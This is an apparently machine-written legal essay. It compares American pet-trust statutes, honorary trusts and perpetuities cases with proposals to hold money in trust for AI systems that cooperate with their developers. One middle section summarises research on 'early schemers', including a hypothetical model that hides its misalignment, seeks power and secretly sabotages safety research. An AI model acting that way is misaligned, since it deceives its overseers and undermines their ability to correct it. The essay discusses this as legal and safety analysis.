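# Pet-trust statutes and court reduction of excessive funding as a model for AI trusts

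## Trusts, animals and promises to AI systems

In a pet trust, an owner sets aside money for an animal's care and puts a person or a bank in charge of spending it. An animal cannot own property or sue, and for much of the twentieth century American courts either invalidated such gifts or let the recipient decide whether to honor them. State legislatures began to change this in the 1990s, and every state now has a statute allowing pet trusts. Under the usual statute, the trust lasts as long as the animal lives, a person can go to court on the animal's behalf, and a judge can remove money the animal does not need.

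Some AI safety researchers, who work on preventing harm from advanced AI, have proposed paying AI systems for cooperating with their developers. Like an animal, an AI system cannot own property or sue. Humans would have to hold its money, and the AI could not take them to court if they spent it on something else. Pet-trust law has dealt with the same problem for more than thirty years.

### How a trust works

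Suppose Ruth gives a bank $60,000 to pay for her grandson Daniel's schooling. Ruth is the settlor, the person who creates and funds the trust. The bank is the trustee. It holds legal title to the money, so the account is in its name, but it must use the money as Ruth directed. Daniel is the beneficiary, the person for whom the bank holds the money, and his interest is called equitable title. *The Statutory Pet Trust* (Aflatooni, 2011) lists the elements of any trust as a settlor, property, a trustee with legal title and a beneficiary with equitable title.

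Equitable title matters because a court will protect it. If the bank spends $10,000 of the money on a new lobby, Daniel can sue and a judge can order the bank to put it back. Ruth, the settlor, may be dead by then, as many people create trusts in their wills. The trustee therefore stays honest largely because the beneficiary can sue.

### Why the law wanted a beneficiary who could sue

This requirement comes from the English case *Morice v Bishop of Durham*. Ann Cracherode, who died in 1802, left the Bishop about £30,000 to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he thought best. Her cousins challenged the will, and in 1804 Sir William Grant held that the gift failed. He reasoned that a trustee whom no court can control is really an owner, and that for a court to have control, "There must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance." Lord Eldon agreed on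 appeal the next year, and the money went to the next of kin.

Charitable trusts are the exception to the beneficiary requirement. No particular person owns the benefit of a charitable trust, but in England the Attorney General can take its trustees to court. Brown and Iwobi, in *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales*, trace the requirement from *Morice* to the 1952 decision in *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts*, where the judge again asked for somebody able to enforce the trust. They also point out that the Attorney General's role weakens the argument for the requirement, since it shows that a trust can be enforced by someone who doesn't benefit from it. American legislatures later relied on the same possibility when they let a person enforce a trust on an animal's behalf.

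Before pet-trust statutes, a gift to a dog faced several legal objections. *Pet Animals* (Beyer, 2000) collects the cases. One objection was that a dog is property, and property cannot hold title to other property. Thelma Russell of California left everything to her friend Chester Quinn and her dog, Roxy. In 1968 the state's Supreme Court held that Roxy's half of the gift was void, and that half passed to Russell's niece. An owner usually could not treat the gift as charitable either, because money for one named animal does not benefit the community as money for animals in general does.

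Another obstacle was the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long an owner can tie up property at common law. The limit is the lifetime of a person already alive when the trust takes effect, plus 21 years. A trust for a dog's lifetime had no human life to count from, which left only the 21 years. In *In re Estate of Kelly*, an Irish judge refused to assume that four dogs would die within 21 years of their owner.

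### Honorary trusts

Some courts upheld trusts for animals despite these objections. In *In re Dean* (1888), an English court upheld a direction to spend £750 a year on the testator's horses and hounds for up to fifty years. The challengers argued that nobody could enforce it, but the court replied that judges allowed trusts to put up monuments, which nobody could enforce either. In the first reported American case, in 1923, a Kentucky court upheld a gift of $1,000 for a dog called Dick, whose owner wanted him to have a bed by the fire and three meals a day. The court relied on a Kentucky statute that validated gifts for any "humane purpose", and most states had no similar statute.

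The honorary trust spread instead. In this kind of trust, a trustee may carry out a purpose such as feeding a dog, but no one can force the trustee to do it. The *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, explained it with an example that Beyer reprints. A man leaves his dog Fido to a friend, along with $1,000 to support the dog for twenty years. The friend may spend the money on Fido. If he refuses, the money goes back to the dead man's estate.

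Honorary trusts gave heirs some protection but gave the animal none. Marie Holzmann of Florida left $25,000 to her friend Jo Ellen Phillips for the care of two Irish setters, Riley and Shaun. According to Aflatooni, Holzmann's family decided two days after her death to have both dogs put down. No one was responsible for representing the dogs, either then or in the court case that followed. Phillips kept the money, and Holzmann's parents asked a court to return it to the estate. In 1998 an appeal court did so because the gift was an honorary trust whose purpose no longer existed.

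Other courts read an owner's instructions as a mere wish and gave the money to the caretaker outright. That saved the gift from failing, though it did not always help the animal. In *In re Bloch*, people who had supposedly agreed to look after a dog and some cats never tried to, but the court let them keep the property.

### The pet-trust statutes

In 1990, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for states to adopt, added section 2-907 to the Uniform Probate Code, its model law on wills and estates. The section made a trust for a pet valid and enforceable. The owner could name someone to enforce the trust, and a court could appoint someone if the owner did not. A court could also reduce the fund if it substantially exceeded what the animal required. The 1990 text limited these trusts to 21 years and allowed owners to provide for an animal's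 offspring, but a 1993 revision dropped both provisions.

The commissioners thought some states might find the idea too radical, so they labelled the section optional. When Beyer wrote in 2000, more than half of the states with the Uniform Probate Code had left it out. That year the commissioners tried again with the Uniform Trust Code. Section 408 covers trusts for animals, including trusts that start while the owner is alive, and section 409 covers most other non-charitable purposes.

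This second model did much better. Aflatooni counted pet-trust laws in 46 states and the District of Columbia in 2011, a figure that is still cited but out of date. According to *Pet Trust Laws*, a state-by-state list that the animal-welfare charity ASPCA last updated in September 2023, Kentucky, Louisiana and Mississippi passed statutes in 2015, and Minnesota became the last state to do so in 2016. That list and the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Map of States with Companion Animal (Pet) Trust Laws* both show laws in all 50 states and the District of Columbia.

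The 50 states' laws vary. Idaho, for example, has no statute specifically for animals, and owners there use a general law on purpose trusts, which are non-charitable trusts that a settlor creates for a purpose, with no ascertainable beneficiary. Because an AI is not an animal, a law like Idaho's may matter more to AI trusts than the laws of the other 49 states.

### Why anyone would want to pay an AI

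An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developer, the company that trains or runs it, did not intend. A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its misalignment, behaving well where it expects people to check and doing harm where it expects them not to. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) considers what a developer could offer early schemers, which are capable enough to do damage but have at most about a 1% chance of winning significant control over the future.

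Their example is a fictional model called CoCo-Q, which works inside an AI company in March 2028. CoCo-Q wants power but knows it cannot get it. It mostly does its job, but occasionally sabotages safety research, particularly research that might expose it. The company never finds out, deploys a more capable misaligned model in December, and loses control of that model. They argue that a deal with CoCo-Q could have given the company warning in time.

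CoCo-Q might accept because its other options are poor. It can expect a newer model to replace it soon. Sabotage would pay off only if a later AI took over and cared about what CoCo-Q wanted, and a different training run may well produce different goals. Humans can make an explicit offer today, which a model that does not exist yet cannot do.

In return for payment, the AI would demonstrate how it is misaligned, stop its sabotage, report the security holes it knows about and do honest research. The payment would be a donation to a foundation, earmarked for that AI's interests. The AI and the foundation's trustees would decide together how to use it. They might buy computing time for the AI to think over its values, give to a cause it favours or invest the money for later, but they could not spend it on anything harmful.

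Most of the money would stay invested in escrow until society is stable and people have better tools for judging whether the AI kept its side of the agreement. That could take many years. The foundation might have to make sure someone keeps the AI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the records of what it did, so that people have the evidence they need to judge it.

The main attraction of a foundation is that the AI would not have to rely on the developer. It would have to rely on the trustees instead, and this part of the plan is underdeveloped. Stastny and colleagues note that AIs are not legal persons and that humans would have to make contracts for them. They expect it to be hard to bind the trustees by law to an AI's interests, so they also recommend choosing trustees who care about the mission. They would like some legal recourse against a board that betrays the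 AI, but leave open who would bring the case. Unless someone can, the foundation resembles an honorary trust, which works only as long as the trustees are willing to carry it out.

A more direct approach would be to let AIs own property and make contracts themselves. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for these rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. An AI that had them could perhaps be an ordinary beneficiary and sue its own trustee. No AI has these rights now, so an AI compensation trust, which pays or benefits an AI system in return for its cooperation, has to work without them.

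### The AI's doubt about payment

Stastny and colleagues think the hardest part of any deal is making the promise believable. They borrow from the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that one reason rational states go to war, even when both would do better to settle, is that neither can be sure the other will keep to the settlement later. This problem is especially sharp in a deal with an AI because the AI delivers first. Once it has confessed to scheming, the developer has the information and may not have to keep its side of the deal until years later.

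A human worker in that position could sue, but no law even forbids fraud against an AI, as *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes. The draft comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The AI may also doubt that the offer is real. Developers decide what a model sees in training and routinely put models into invented situations to see how they behave, so a genuine offer can look like another test. Under the draft policy, a company would reserve special tags for statements it guarantees to be true, keep the weights of every model it deploys, and state an intention to compensate AIs harmed by helping it, without firmly committing to pay.

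A developer can try to make up for doubt by offering more, though a very large offer may itself be hard to believe. The arithmetic in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) shows how much depends on trust. The paper proposes training AIs to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. In its main example, an AI with wealth of w dollars has utility

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

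which rises towards 1 and never passes it. The AI can rebel, with a 50% chance of gaining almost unlimited wealth and a 50% chance of ending with nothing, so rebellion is worth 0.5. Or it can cooperate for a promised sum x. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that the humans will pay, cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). That exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394, which comes to roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year.

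The same formula requires a larger payment when the AI is less confident of being paid. About $81 is enough if the AI puts the chance of payment at 90%, and about $180 if it puts the chance at 60%. At 50% or lower, no sum is enough, because even infinite wealth has a utility of only 1. The example is stylised and assumes that someone has successfully trained the AI to be risk-averse, but it suggests that a legal rule that makes payment less certain could harm a deal more than a modest budget would.

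### Objections, and what has happened so far

Many people find the idea of making deals with AIs alarming. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* would have the AI rely on contracts held by humans it trusts. One objection was that it is not in humanity's interests for prominent researchers and public figures to believe they owe something to a non-human entity. In the same discussion, Stephen Fowler compared such deals to "a literal Faustian bargain" and thought people were very unlikely to bargain successfully with hostile systems that excel at manipulation. He also worried about a culture in which individual researchers feel free to negotiate with misaligned AIs.

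Another participant suggested that the promises should mainly affect what humans do in the far future, once the danger has passed, and Fowler was inclined to agree. Escrow roughly achieves this, because the AI gets little to spend while its spending could still do harm. Escrow does less to prevent manipulation, because the bargaining has to happen now, with the AI taking part, and a foundation would add people with a duty to take the AI's side.

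*Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a survey of the debate in the AI news publication Transformer, raises further practical doubts. Rewarding a model for evidence of its past scheming might teach it to scheme and save the evidence. It is also unclear whether a deal with one running copy of a model binds the other copies, and nobody knows what, if anything, an AI wants.

One test provides a little evidence on that last point. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic offered Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, a chance to object to tasks it disliked, together with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But offering money made no more difference than offering to pass the model's objections on to Fish. The test therefore gives little reason to think the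 money mattered, though it does show a model responding to an offer and humans keeping a promise.

Supporters reply that the possible benefit is large relative to the cost. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* imagines a company that promises 10% of its equity for payments to AIs, and estimates that this would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by roughly 1% in relative terms, or 0.1 percentage points. Its author calls the estimate scrappy. The essay also argues that it would be shameful to ask an AI for help, get it and then not pay.

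The proposals of 2026 have not changed the basic position. *Risk-Averse AIs* sets out what to pay and why, and Transformer describes people who want to run more experiments and actually keep the promises they make in them. The completed payment it reports, the $4,000, went to charity and needed no trust. A foundation that holds money for an AI over many years would be new, and its drafters would have to settle matters that the pet-trust statutes already settle for animals.

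A pet trust ends when the animal dies, and an AI system has no obvious equivalent of death. The owner names, or a court appoints, someone to enforce a pet trust. With an AI, the developer takes the owner's place, and it may be the party the AI distrusts. Courts can also reduce a pet trust's funding if they find it excessive. A New York judge did this to the trust that the hotel owner Leona Helmsley left for her dog, and an AI weighing a developer's promise would have to allow for the chance that a judge might also reduce its trust.

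## Which statute would govern a trust for an AI

In states that have adopted the Uniform Trust Code, a trust to pay an AI would probably come under section 409, the general provision on purpose trusts. Section 408, the pet-trust provision, covers only animals. The two sections share much of their wording, so a judge deciding an AI trust case could still learn from pet-trust cases.

### What section 408 provides

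The Maine Legislature's *Trust for care of animal* and Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Trust for care of animal* (2006) are almost identical versions of section 408, each with three parts. The Pennsylvania text comes with the model-law commissioners' official comment.

The first part lets a settlor create a trust to care for an animal that is alive during the settlor's lifetime. According to the comment, this can include an animal still in gestation when the trust begins. A cat owner can therefore provide for her cat and its unborn kittens, but not for later generations. The trust ends when the last animal it covers dies.

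The second part keeps the Probate Code's rule that the settlor can name an enforcer to hold the trustee to its duties, and that a court can name one if the settlor doesn't. Anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. The commissioners borrowed this idea from guardianship law, which lets a person concerned about a child or an incapacitated adult go to court for them. Another section of the code gives the enforcer a beneficiary's right to receive notices and give consents.

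Under the third part, the trustee can spend the money only on the use the settlor intended. The excess-funds clause makes an exception when a court finds that the trust holds more than that use requires. The surplus then goes wherever the trust document specifies. If the document doesn't specify, the surplus goes back to the settlor or, if the settlor is dead, to the people who inherit from the settlor.

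### What section 409 provides

Section 409 applies to purpose trusts "except as otherwise provided" in section 408 or another statute, so it covers any that those laws don't. The settlor can state a valid purpose or let the trustee choose one. This would suit Stastny and colleagues' foundation, which would choose its spending later.

Some states have changed the section. The Minnesota Legislature's *Noncharitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary* and the Vermont General Assembly's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* keep the model text's rule that nobody can enforce the trust for more than 21 years. The Maine Legislature's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* omits it. Colorado uses older wording from the Uniform Probate Code. Under that wording, the trustee "may" perform the trust for up to 21 years, according to Counsel Stack's *Colo. Rev. Stat.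 § 15-5-409* (2026).

| | Section 408 | Section 409 |
|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | Care of one or more animals alive during the settlor's lifetime | Other valid non-charitable purposes with no ascertainable beneficiary |
| **Term** | Until the last animal dies | 21 years in the model text; no such limit in Maine's version |
| **Enforcer** | Named in the trust or appointed by a court; anyone interested in the animal's welfare can apply | Named in the trust or appointed by a court; no rule on who can apply |
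| **Excess** | A court can release what the intended use does not require | Same |

The excess-funds clauses in Maine's two sections match word for word. A decision about whether a dog's trust holds too much money would therefore help a judge interpret the same words in an AI's trust, though it would not be binding.

### Why an AI is not an animal

Section 408 does not define "animal", but the rest of the section suggests the ordinary meaning, because the animal has to be alive, it needs care, and its death ends the trust. An AI system doesn't fit this description. A company can store a model's weights for years and then run them again, or run thousands of copies at once, and neither corresponds to a birth or a death.

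Legislators have also treated animals and AI as separate categories. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) lists artificial intelligence first and nonhuman animals tenth among eleven kinds of thing that cannot be legal persons. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* excludes both "artificial intelligence" and "an animal" from the definition of a person. If "animal" already included AI, legislators would have had little reason to list both.

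Older pet statutes, such as section 2-907 of the Uniform Probate Code and New York's statute, are narrower still because they apply only to a "domestic or pet animal". An AI companion would have to be an animal to qualify, even if someone called it a pet. The Probate Code has a separate rule for other non-charitable purposes. New York's pet statute has no such rule, so an AI trust there could face the common-law objection from *Morice* that nobody has a right to enforce it.

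Even in a state that has enacted section 409, some trusts connected with an AI would fall outside it. A trust that could pay only charities a model chooses, like those that received the $4,000 in the Claude 3 Opus test, might count as a charitable trust, which the attorney general could enforce. If a model chose particular people to receive its payment, they could be ordinary beneficiaries and sue to enforce the trust themselves. Section 409 would matter most when the money is for the AI's own use, such as buying it computing time or storing its weights.

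### Could a court extend section 408 to AI?

A lawyer for an AI trust might ask a court to apply section 408 anyway, arguing that courts should treat similar cases alike. The commissioners wrote the section because no one could enforce a trust for an animal, and a trust for an AI has the same problem. In 2000, the commissioners had little reason to think about paying AI systems.

If a court applied section 408 to an AI by analogy, the trust could avoid the 21-year limit, and anyone interested in the AI's welfare could ask the court to appoint an enforcer. A court probably would not do so, because section 409 already covers the case and courts reason by analogy mainly when no rule applies. The official comment also describes section 408 as dealing with "a particular type of honorary trust". The reason for the longer term fits an AI less well too, since a pet trust ends when the animal dies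 and an AI's "lifetime" might never end.

The Probate Code's rule that courts must read a pet owner's trust document generously would not let them treat software as an animal. The rule concerns what the owner meant, so it would help a dog whose owner wrote a vague will.

A more modest use of section 408, the pet-trust statute, is more likely to succeed. Section 409 lets a court appoint an enforcer but has no rule on who can ask for one. A judge could follow section 408 by analogy and let a person with a real interest in the AI's welfare apply. This would fill the gap without changing the meaning of "animal".

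Anything more would require legislation. Adding "or an AI system" to section 408 would not be enough, because the statute would need an event other than an animal's death to end the trust. The new text would have to cover payment as well as care. Otherwise, if a developer promised an AI money for a confession, a court might judge the amount by what the AI costs to maintain.

A separate statute might be simpler, and section 409 already allows other statutes to override it. Delaware, Oregon and Illinois have their own purpose-trust statutes. A legislature that wanted only a longer term could instead omit section 409's 21-year limit, as Maine did.

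### Trusts for AI companions

The legal scholar Bridget Crawford argues in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (2026) that current law "most likely" permits purpose trusts to maintain AI companions forever, as it permits trusts for animals and for cryopreserved remains. A trust that lasted forever would have to be governed by the law of a state without the 21-year limit.

Crawford's main claim is that trust law required a beneficiary to ensure that somebody with a legal claim was watching the trustee. In her account, the requirement never rested on a unified theory of human flourishing. This fits the reasoning in *Morice*. If the requirement exists to ensure enforcement, a trust for a non-human is acceptable in principle, provided that someone else watches the trustee.

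She does not conclude that the law should welcome these trusts. She argues that trust law's move from protecting beneficiaries towards carrying out settlors' wishes pushes aside people with rights, gives trustees too much discretion and raises questions about the distribution of wealth. Her most extreme example is trusts for AI companions. *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (Crawford, 2026) raises a similar worry about trusts for embryos, where a stand-in may enforce the trust for a beneficiary who never comes to exist.

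Her remedy is to reclassify and rename purpose trusts and to subject their trustees to stricter duties and more oversight. She would also limit how long the trusts last and how much a settlor could dedicate to one.

An AI companion trust and an AI compensation trust can look alike, since both may pay for computing. Suppose George talks every evening to an AI companion that costs $40 a month, and his will leaves $20,000 to keep it running after he dies. He is much like a pet owner. At today's rate, 21 years of service would cost $10,080, which a judge could compare with the $20,000.

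The case would be easier if George wanted the companion to keep talking to his daughter, because the trust could then serve a person. He could make her the beneficiary. The trustee would pay for the AI on her behalf, and she could sue if the trustee stopped paying.

Suppose a developer puts $20,000 in trust because an AI has agreed to reveal how it sabotaged safety research. The money pays for the information, so a judge can learn little from the AI's running costs about whether the amount is right. Unlike George, the developer also gets something in return, which weakens the complaint that a purpose trust ties up wealth to satisfy its settlor's wishes.

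In this second trust, Crawford's stricter duties and added oversight would help an AI that cannot check on its trustee. Crawford's time limit or cap could make payment less certain, especially if the trustee must wait many years before paying. A cap that applied only to new trusts would do less harm than one that let a court cut a trust after the AI had already cooperated.

### State laws against AI personhood

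Salib and Goldstein would avoid much of this difficulty by letting AI systems own property and make contracts. Some states have instead moved to bar AI personhood. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts such bills in twelve states since 2022, and such laws in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The laws have little immediate effect, since AI systems have no legal rights now, but they stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons later.

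Idaho's law came first, in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces its history. The sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, first proposed denying personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". She soon introduced a version that said "nonhuman animals" and protected corporations, since humans are animals and a corporation is arguably an inanimate object. The final law provides that AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". It preserves the status of corporations and other entities that Idaho already recognised, so a bank can still be a trustee.

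That wording doesn't seem to cover an AI trust with a human or corporate trustee, because the trustee can own the money and the enforcer can sue even if the AI isn't a legal person. The legislature also placed the law in a chapter on the parties to lawsuits, which suggests its clearest effect is to keep an AI from suing in its own name.

Utah's more detailed 2024 law forbids courts, the legislature and other government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in anything on a list that includes AI. It defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of another kind of person. A trust document that named an AI as beneficiary could conflict with this ban, because a beneficiary has equitable title and a court would have to recognise the AI's right to it. A document that set aside money for the purpose of paying the AI, and gave a human the right to enforce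 the trust, would avoid the problem.

Pet trusts are a good answer to the objection that such a trust is contrary to public policy in Idaho or Utah, and so not allowed under the Uniform Trust Code. Both states' laws deny personhood to animals in the same sentence as AI, yet owners in Idaho can use the state's purpose-trust law to provide for their pets. LegalFix's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* (2019) shows that Utah's trust code had a section called "Trust for care of animal" next to its section 409, and the 2024 law does not mention that section. If denying personhood were enough to defeat a purpose trust, it would defeat pet trusts as well.

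The Utah debate supports the same conclusion. Representative Norm Thurston, who backed the bill, said the state already had tools to protect animals without making them persons. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, challenged the law in January 2025. According to Liebman, a trial court dismissed the case that May as nonjusticiable, meaning the court could not properly decide it.

North Dakota and Tennessee instead changed the definition of "person" in their codes. North Dakota's original bill would have barred AI from personhood "or any right personhood entails", but Liebman notes that legislators removed the ban and kept a definition. Tennessee's law dates from April 2026. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) shows that its definition excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine. Corporations still count as persons, according to LegiPlex's *Tennessee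 Senate Bill SB0837* (2025).

The Uniform Trust Code's definitions make it clearer that section 409 would govern a trust for an AI. The Code defines a beneficiary as a person with an interest in the trust, so an AI that is not a person cannot be a beneficiary. It also cannot enforce the trust itself, because section 409 requires a person for that role too.

Other states have considered similar bills. Oklahoma's passed the House but died in May 2026 (BillTrack50, *HB3546*, 2026). Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). In September, a Kentucky legislator proposed a law that would bar AI from being considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

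The Regulatory Review notes that none of the laws and bills it examined has an expiry date or a process for scientific review, which matters for a trust that may hold money for decades. A developer could direct the trustee to pay an AI outright if the law ever allows AI systems to own property, but in Idaho or Utah the legislature would probably have to change the law first.

AI Frontiers lists Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin as states with newer bills to stop AI systems from owning property. Ohio's House Bill 469 is the one most likely to affect a trust. It would bar an AI from being the "owner, controller, or title holder" of any property and attribute "all such assets or interests associated with the AI" to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*).

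A human trustee would hold title, so an ordinary purpose trust should pass the first test. Control is less certain, because Stastny and colleagues want the AI and the trustees to decide together how to use the money, and an AI with a binding vote might count as a controller. The risk would be smaller if the AI could only make requests.

The attribution rule is the larger threat. On a narrow reading, "such assets" means property that the AI would otherwise own or control, so the rule does not cover the trustee's property. A broad reading would treat money held to pay an AI as an interest "associated with" it, which legally belongs to its developer. The developer's creditors might then claim the money, and the AI would again depend on the company whose promise it doubted.

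The bill's purpose favours the narrow reading. Its sponsor, Representative Thaddeus Claggett, said in Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) that courts should hold responsible the human who did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". An openly funded trust with a human trustee does not conceal the humans involved, but a court might be less sympathetic if a developer moved money into an AI's trust to keep it from people the AI had harmed.

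Ohio has not enacted the bill. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page shows it in committee with no vote by the full House, and The Regulatory Review listed it as pending in June 2026. If it passes, adding a sentence to exempt property held by a human or corporate trustee would remove most of the doubt.

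## How long the trust lasts

A pet trust lasts until the pet dies, but Section 409, which would probably govern an AI's trust, usually sets a fixed term of years. If the term ends before an AI is paid, the AI could lose the money, because unspent funds then normally go to someone else.

### Why animal lives did not count

Both terms are exceptions to the rule against perpetuities. New York's version, which the state's Court of Appeals quotes in *Bleecker St. Tenants Corp. v Bleeker Jones LLC*, requires that someone's right to the property become certain, or vest, within a particular person's lifetime plus 21 years. Lawyers call that person the measuring life. Courts applied the same limit to how long an honorary trust could run.

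Ruth, the grandmother in the earlier example, could leave money to support Daniel for as long as he lives, because Daniel can be the measuring life. If she left money to support her tortoise for as long as it lives, some courts would void the gift, and others would let it run for 21 years.

Only human lives counted, partly because an owner could otherwise extend the limit by choosing a long-lived animal. The judge in *Kelly*, the Irish case about four dogs, thought it absurd to count the life of a carp or a tortoise that might live more than a hundred years. Dogs didn't count either. Beyer quotes a comment in the *Restatement of Property* that excludes every animal, including those that usually die sooner than people do.

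Judges also voided gifts that could run too long, however unlikely that was. In *Kelly*, the judge would not assume that even a butterfly would die within 21 years of its owner, and remarked that the neighbours' dogs and cats were "unpleasantly long-lived". The owner had left £100, to be spent at £4 a year on each of four dogs, so the money would have run out in a little over six years. The judge allowed the spending on the dogs for up to 21 years but struck down the gift of whatever remained when they died.

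New York courts were harsher. In *In re Mills' Estate* (1952), an owner told her executor to set aside enough money to earn $100 a year for her pets until the last of them died. The court held that only human lives could measure the term, and the gift for the pets failed.

A court that would not use a tortoise's life to measure how long a trust can last is unlikely to use a model's, because people can keep copying the model's weights indefinitely.

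### Searight and the size of the fund

George Searight of Wayne County, Ohio, died in 1948 and left his dog, Trixie, to Florence Hand. He also left $1,000 in a savings account, from which his executor was to pay Hand 75 cents a day as long as Trixie lived. Anything left when Trixie died would go to whichever of five named people were still alive. The state's tax department, which wanted inheritance tax on the money, argued that the gift was invalid.

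Searight had tied the payments to a dog's life, which had sunk other owners' gifts. The Court of Appeals of Ohio, in *In re Searight's Estate* (1950), upheld his gift anyway, because the money could not last long enough to break the rule:

$1,000 ÷ $0.75 a day = 1,333⅓ days, or 3 years and 238⅓ days

The court also allowed for interest at 6%, a high rate at the time, and calculated that the money would last 4 years and 57½ days. That is about two weeks too long, because adding interest every six months on the average balance, as the court described, leaves $31.37 after four years, which pays for another 42 days. The mistake made no difference, since both figures are far below 21 years.

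Searight's will did not expressly set a time limit. The court presumed that Searight knew the rule and had written his will to comply with it.

Under this reasoning, the size of a fund determines how long it can legally last. Suppose a fund of F dollars earns interest at a rate r, and the trustee spends c dollars a year at a steady pace. If interest is added continuously, the fund lasts T years, where

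T = −(1/r) × ln(1 − rF/c)

The formula works only if the yearly interest, rF, is less than the yearly spending. Otherwise the fund never runs out.

Trixie's care cost $273.75 a year. At 6% interest, about $3,270 would have supported her for 21 years, and $4,562.50 would have supported her forever. Under the court's reasoning, a $3,000 gift for her would therefore have been valid but a $5,000 gift would not, so a larger gift was more likely to be struck down. Pennsylvania courts avoided this problem in three cases between 1974 and 1984. According to Beyer, they ended the trust after 21 years if the animals were still alive.

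The approach in *Searight* would rarely help an AI. Even without interest, George's $20,000 would keep his $40-a-month AI companion running for 41 years and 8 months. An AI compensation trust would be even less likely to qualify, because its money stays invested while people wait to judge whether the AI cooperated. Trixie's fund shrank every day, but $4,000 invested at 5% a year grows to about $11,100 in 21 years, so there is no date by which it must run out.

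### The animal's own life as the limit

Section 408 removed the problem for pets by letting a trust last for the animals' lives. Its only limit is on which animals the trust can cover. According to the official comment in the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes, the settlor can add animals after creating the trust, but only until the settlor dies.

A fixed term suits pet trusts badly because some animals outlive it. New York's 1996 statute ended a pet trust when the last animal died or after 21 years, whichever came first. In January 2010, the Association of the Bar of the City of New York pointed out in its *Report on Legislation by the Committee on Legal Issues Pertaining to Animals* that horses often live to 30 and some parrots to 90.

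The 21-year limit could also cut off support for dogs and cats. If an owner created a trust in case she became too ill to look after her pets, and died 15 years later, only six years would remain for the younger animals. The legislature removed the limit through the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3070* (2009) and its Assembly counterpart, which the governor signed.

Under section 408, a trust could last 90 years for a parrot that hatches shortly before its owner dies, and more than a century for a tortoise. The judge in *Kelly* thought this absurd, but the trust does have a definite end, because the animal will eventually die and people can usually tell when it has.

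### Fixed terms for other purposes

The model text of section 409 stops enforcement after 21 years but does not say that the trust ends. Illinois ends the trust at that point. Public.Law's copy of the California statute allows a trustee to carry out such a trust for only 21 years, even if the trust document gives a longer term.

The Arizona Legislature set a 90-year limit. Arizona also has an older provision based on the Probate Code, *Honorary trusts; trusts for pets; conditions* in the Arizona Revised Statutes. It sets the same limit for general purposes but lets a pet trust continue until the last animal it covers dies.

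These differences in wording would matter after the 21 years. Under the model text, a willing trustee might argue that it can still pay the AI, while in California and Illinois it would have to stop. Neither result would reassure an AI that doubts the trustee's goodwill, because even under the model text the arrangement would have become something like an honorary trust.

Illinois also sends any unspent money to whoever the trust document names, or back to the settlor if it names nobody. Under that default, a developer that funded an AI's trust would profit if the people judging the AI's cooperation took more than 21 years. The trust document can remove that incentive by naming someone else.

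### A company has no natural lifetime

A legislature that copied section 408 would allow trusts for any AI system "alive during the settlor's lifetime". If the settlor were a person, no system could be added after that person died. But a developer is usually a company, which can exist indefinitely, so it could keep adding new models to the trust for as long as it stayed in business.

The rule about animals in gestation would add nothing either. A model still in training when the trust began might count as the equivalent of an unborn animal, but the company could just as easily add it to the trust after training finished.

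In *Symphony Space v. Pergola Properties* (1996), New York's highest court considered how the common law applies to a deal between corporations whose documents named no measuring lives. It concluded that in such a case "the perpetuities period is simply 21 years", as quoted in a later ruling on FindLaw.

A developer could try to get around this by naming measuring lives, such as its ten youngest employees, and having the trust end 21 years after the last of them dies. That could work where only the common-law rule applies. It would not extend a term under section 409, because the limits of 21 years in the model text and 90 years in Arizona are fixed and not measured by anyone's life.

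### What would count as a model's death

A version of section 408 for AI would also need an event to end the trust. The closest equivalents of an animal's death are the model's withdrawal from service, the end of its last running copy and the deletion of its weights.

**Withdrawal from service** is the easiest event to assign a date to. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists each model's retirement date, after which customers' requests to it fail. Retirement can come soon. Anthropic retired a version of Claude Opus 4.1 dated August 5, 2025, exactly one year later.

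A model can leave service in stages. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they offer. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but still offered versions of it to software developers in October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

A withdrawn model can also come back. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Washington pulled Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. By late November, Anthropic listed the model as active again. A trust that ended when the model was withdrawn might already have given its money away by then.

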